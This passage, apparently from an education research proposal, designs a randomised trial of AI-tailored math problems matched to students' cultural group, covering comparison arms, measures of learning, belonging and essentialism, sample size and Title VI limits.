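All five would use the same calculations, numbers and reading level, and teachers would check this before students saw the problems. The last group matters because a problem about trimming video clips may be better simply because it is specific. If students learn as much from a stranger's details as from their own, the benefit doesn't come from personal fit.

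Comparing the group label with the broad mix would show whether matching lessons to students' culture helps more than variety alone. The textbook group is needed because AI could make lessons worse overall. In one trial listed by Stanford SCALE, giving teachers an AI support tool lowered students' intrinsic motivation by 0.11 standard deviations.

Researchers should measure learning with untailored problems, at the end and again a few months later. To measure belonging, they could ask students before and after whether their schoolwork seems meant for people like them. They should report the answers separately for students who don't identify with their recorded group, because an average could hide results like those of the boy in the last example.

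To measure essentialism, researchers could adapt the question about the Zarpie baby and ask how many out of ten Mexican American children like tacos. Every student should answer, since a White student who sees all his Mexican American classmates get taco problems may generalize about Mexican Americans more than those classmates do. Because students can see each other's problems, everyone in a class should get the same type.

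The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, it would need about 1,570 students in each group if researchers randomised students individually. Randomising whole classes would require more students, because classmates tend to get similar scores. With 25 students per class and a modest correlation of 0.05 between classmates' scores, each group would need about 138 classes, or nearly 700 across all five groups. Adjusting for earlier test scores or dropping some of the groups would reduce that number.

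Title VI would make the group-label arm the hardest to run in an American public school. Researchers could begin with the other four arms and test the group-label arm separately, in short sessions outside school with volunteers whose parents have agreed. Short sessions might show whether students like the problems and can solve them, but probably not what students would learn about each other from a year of them.
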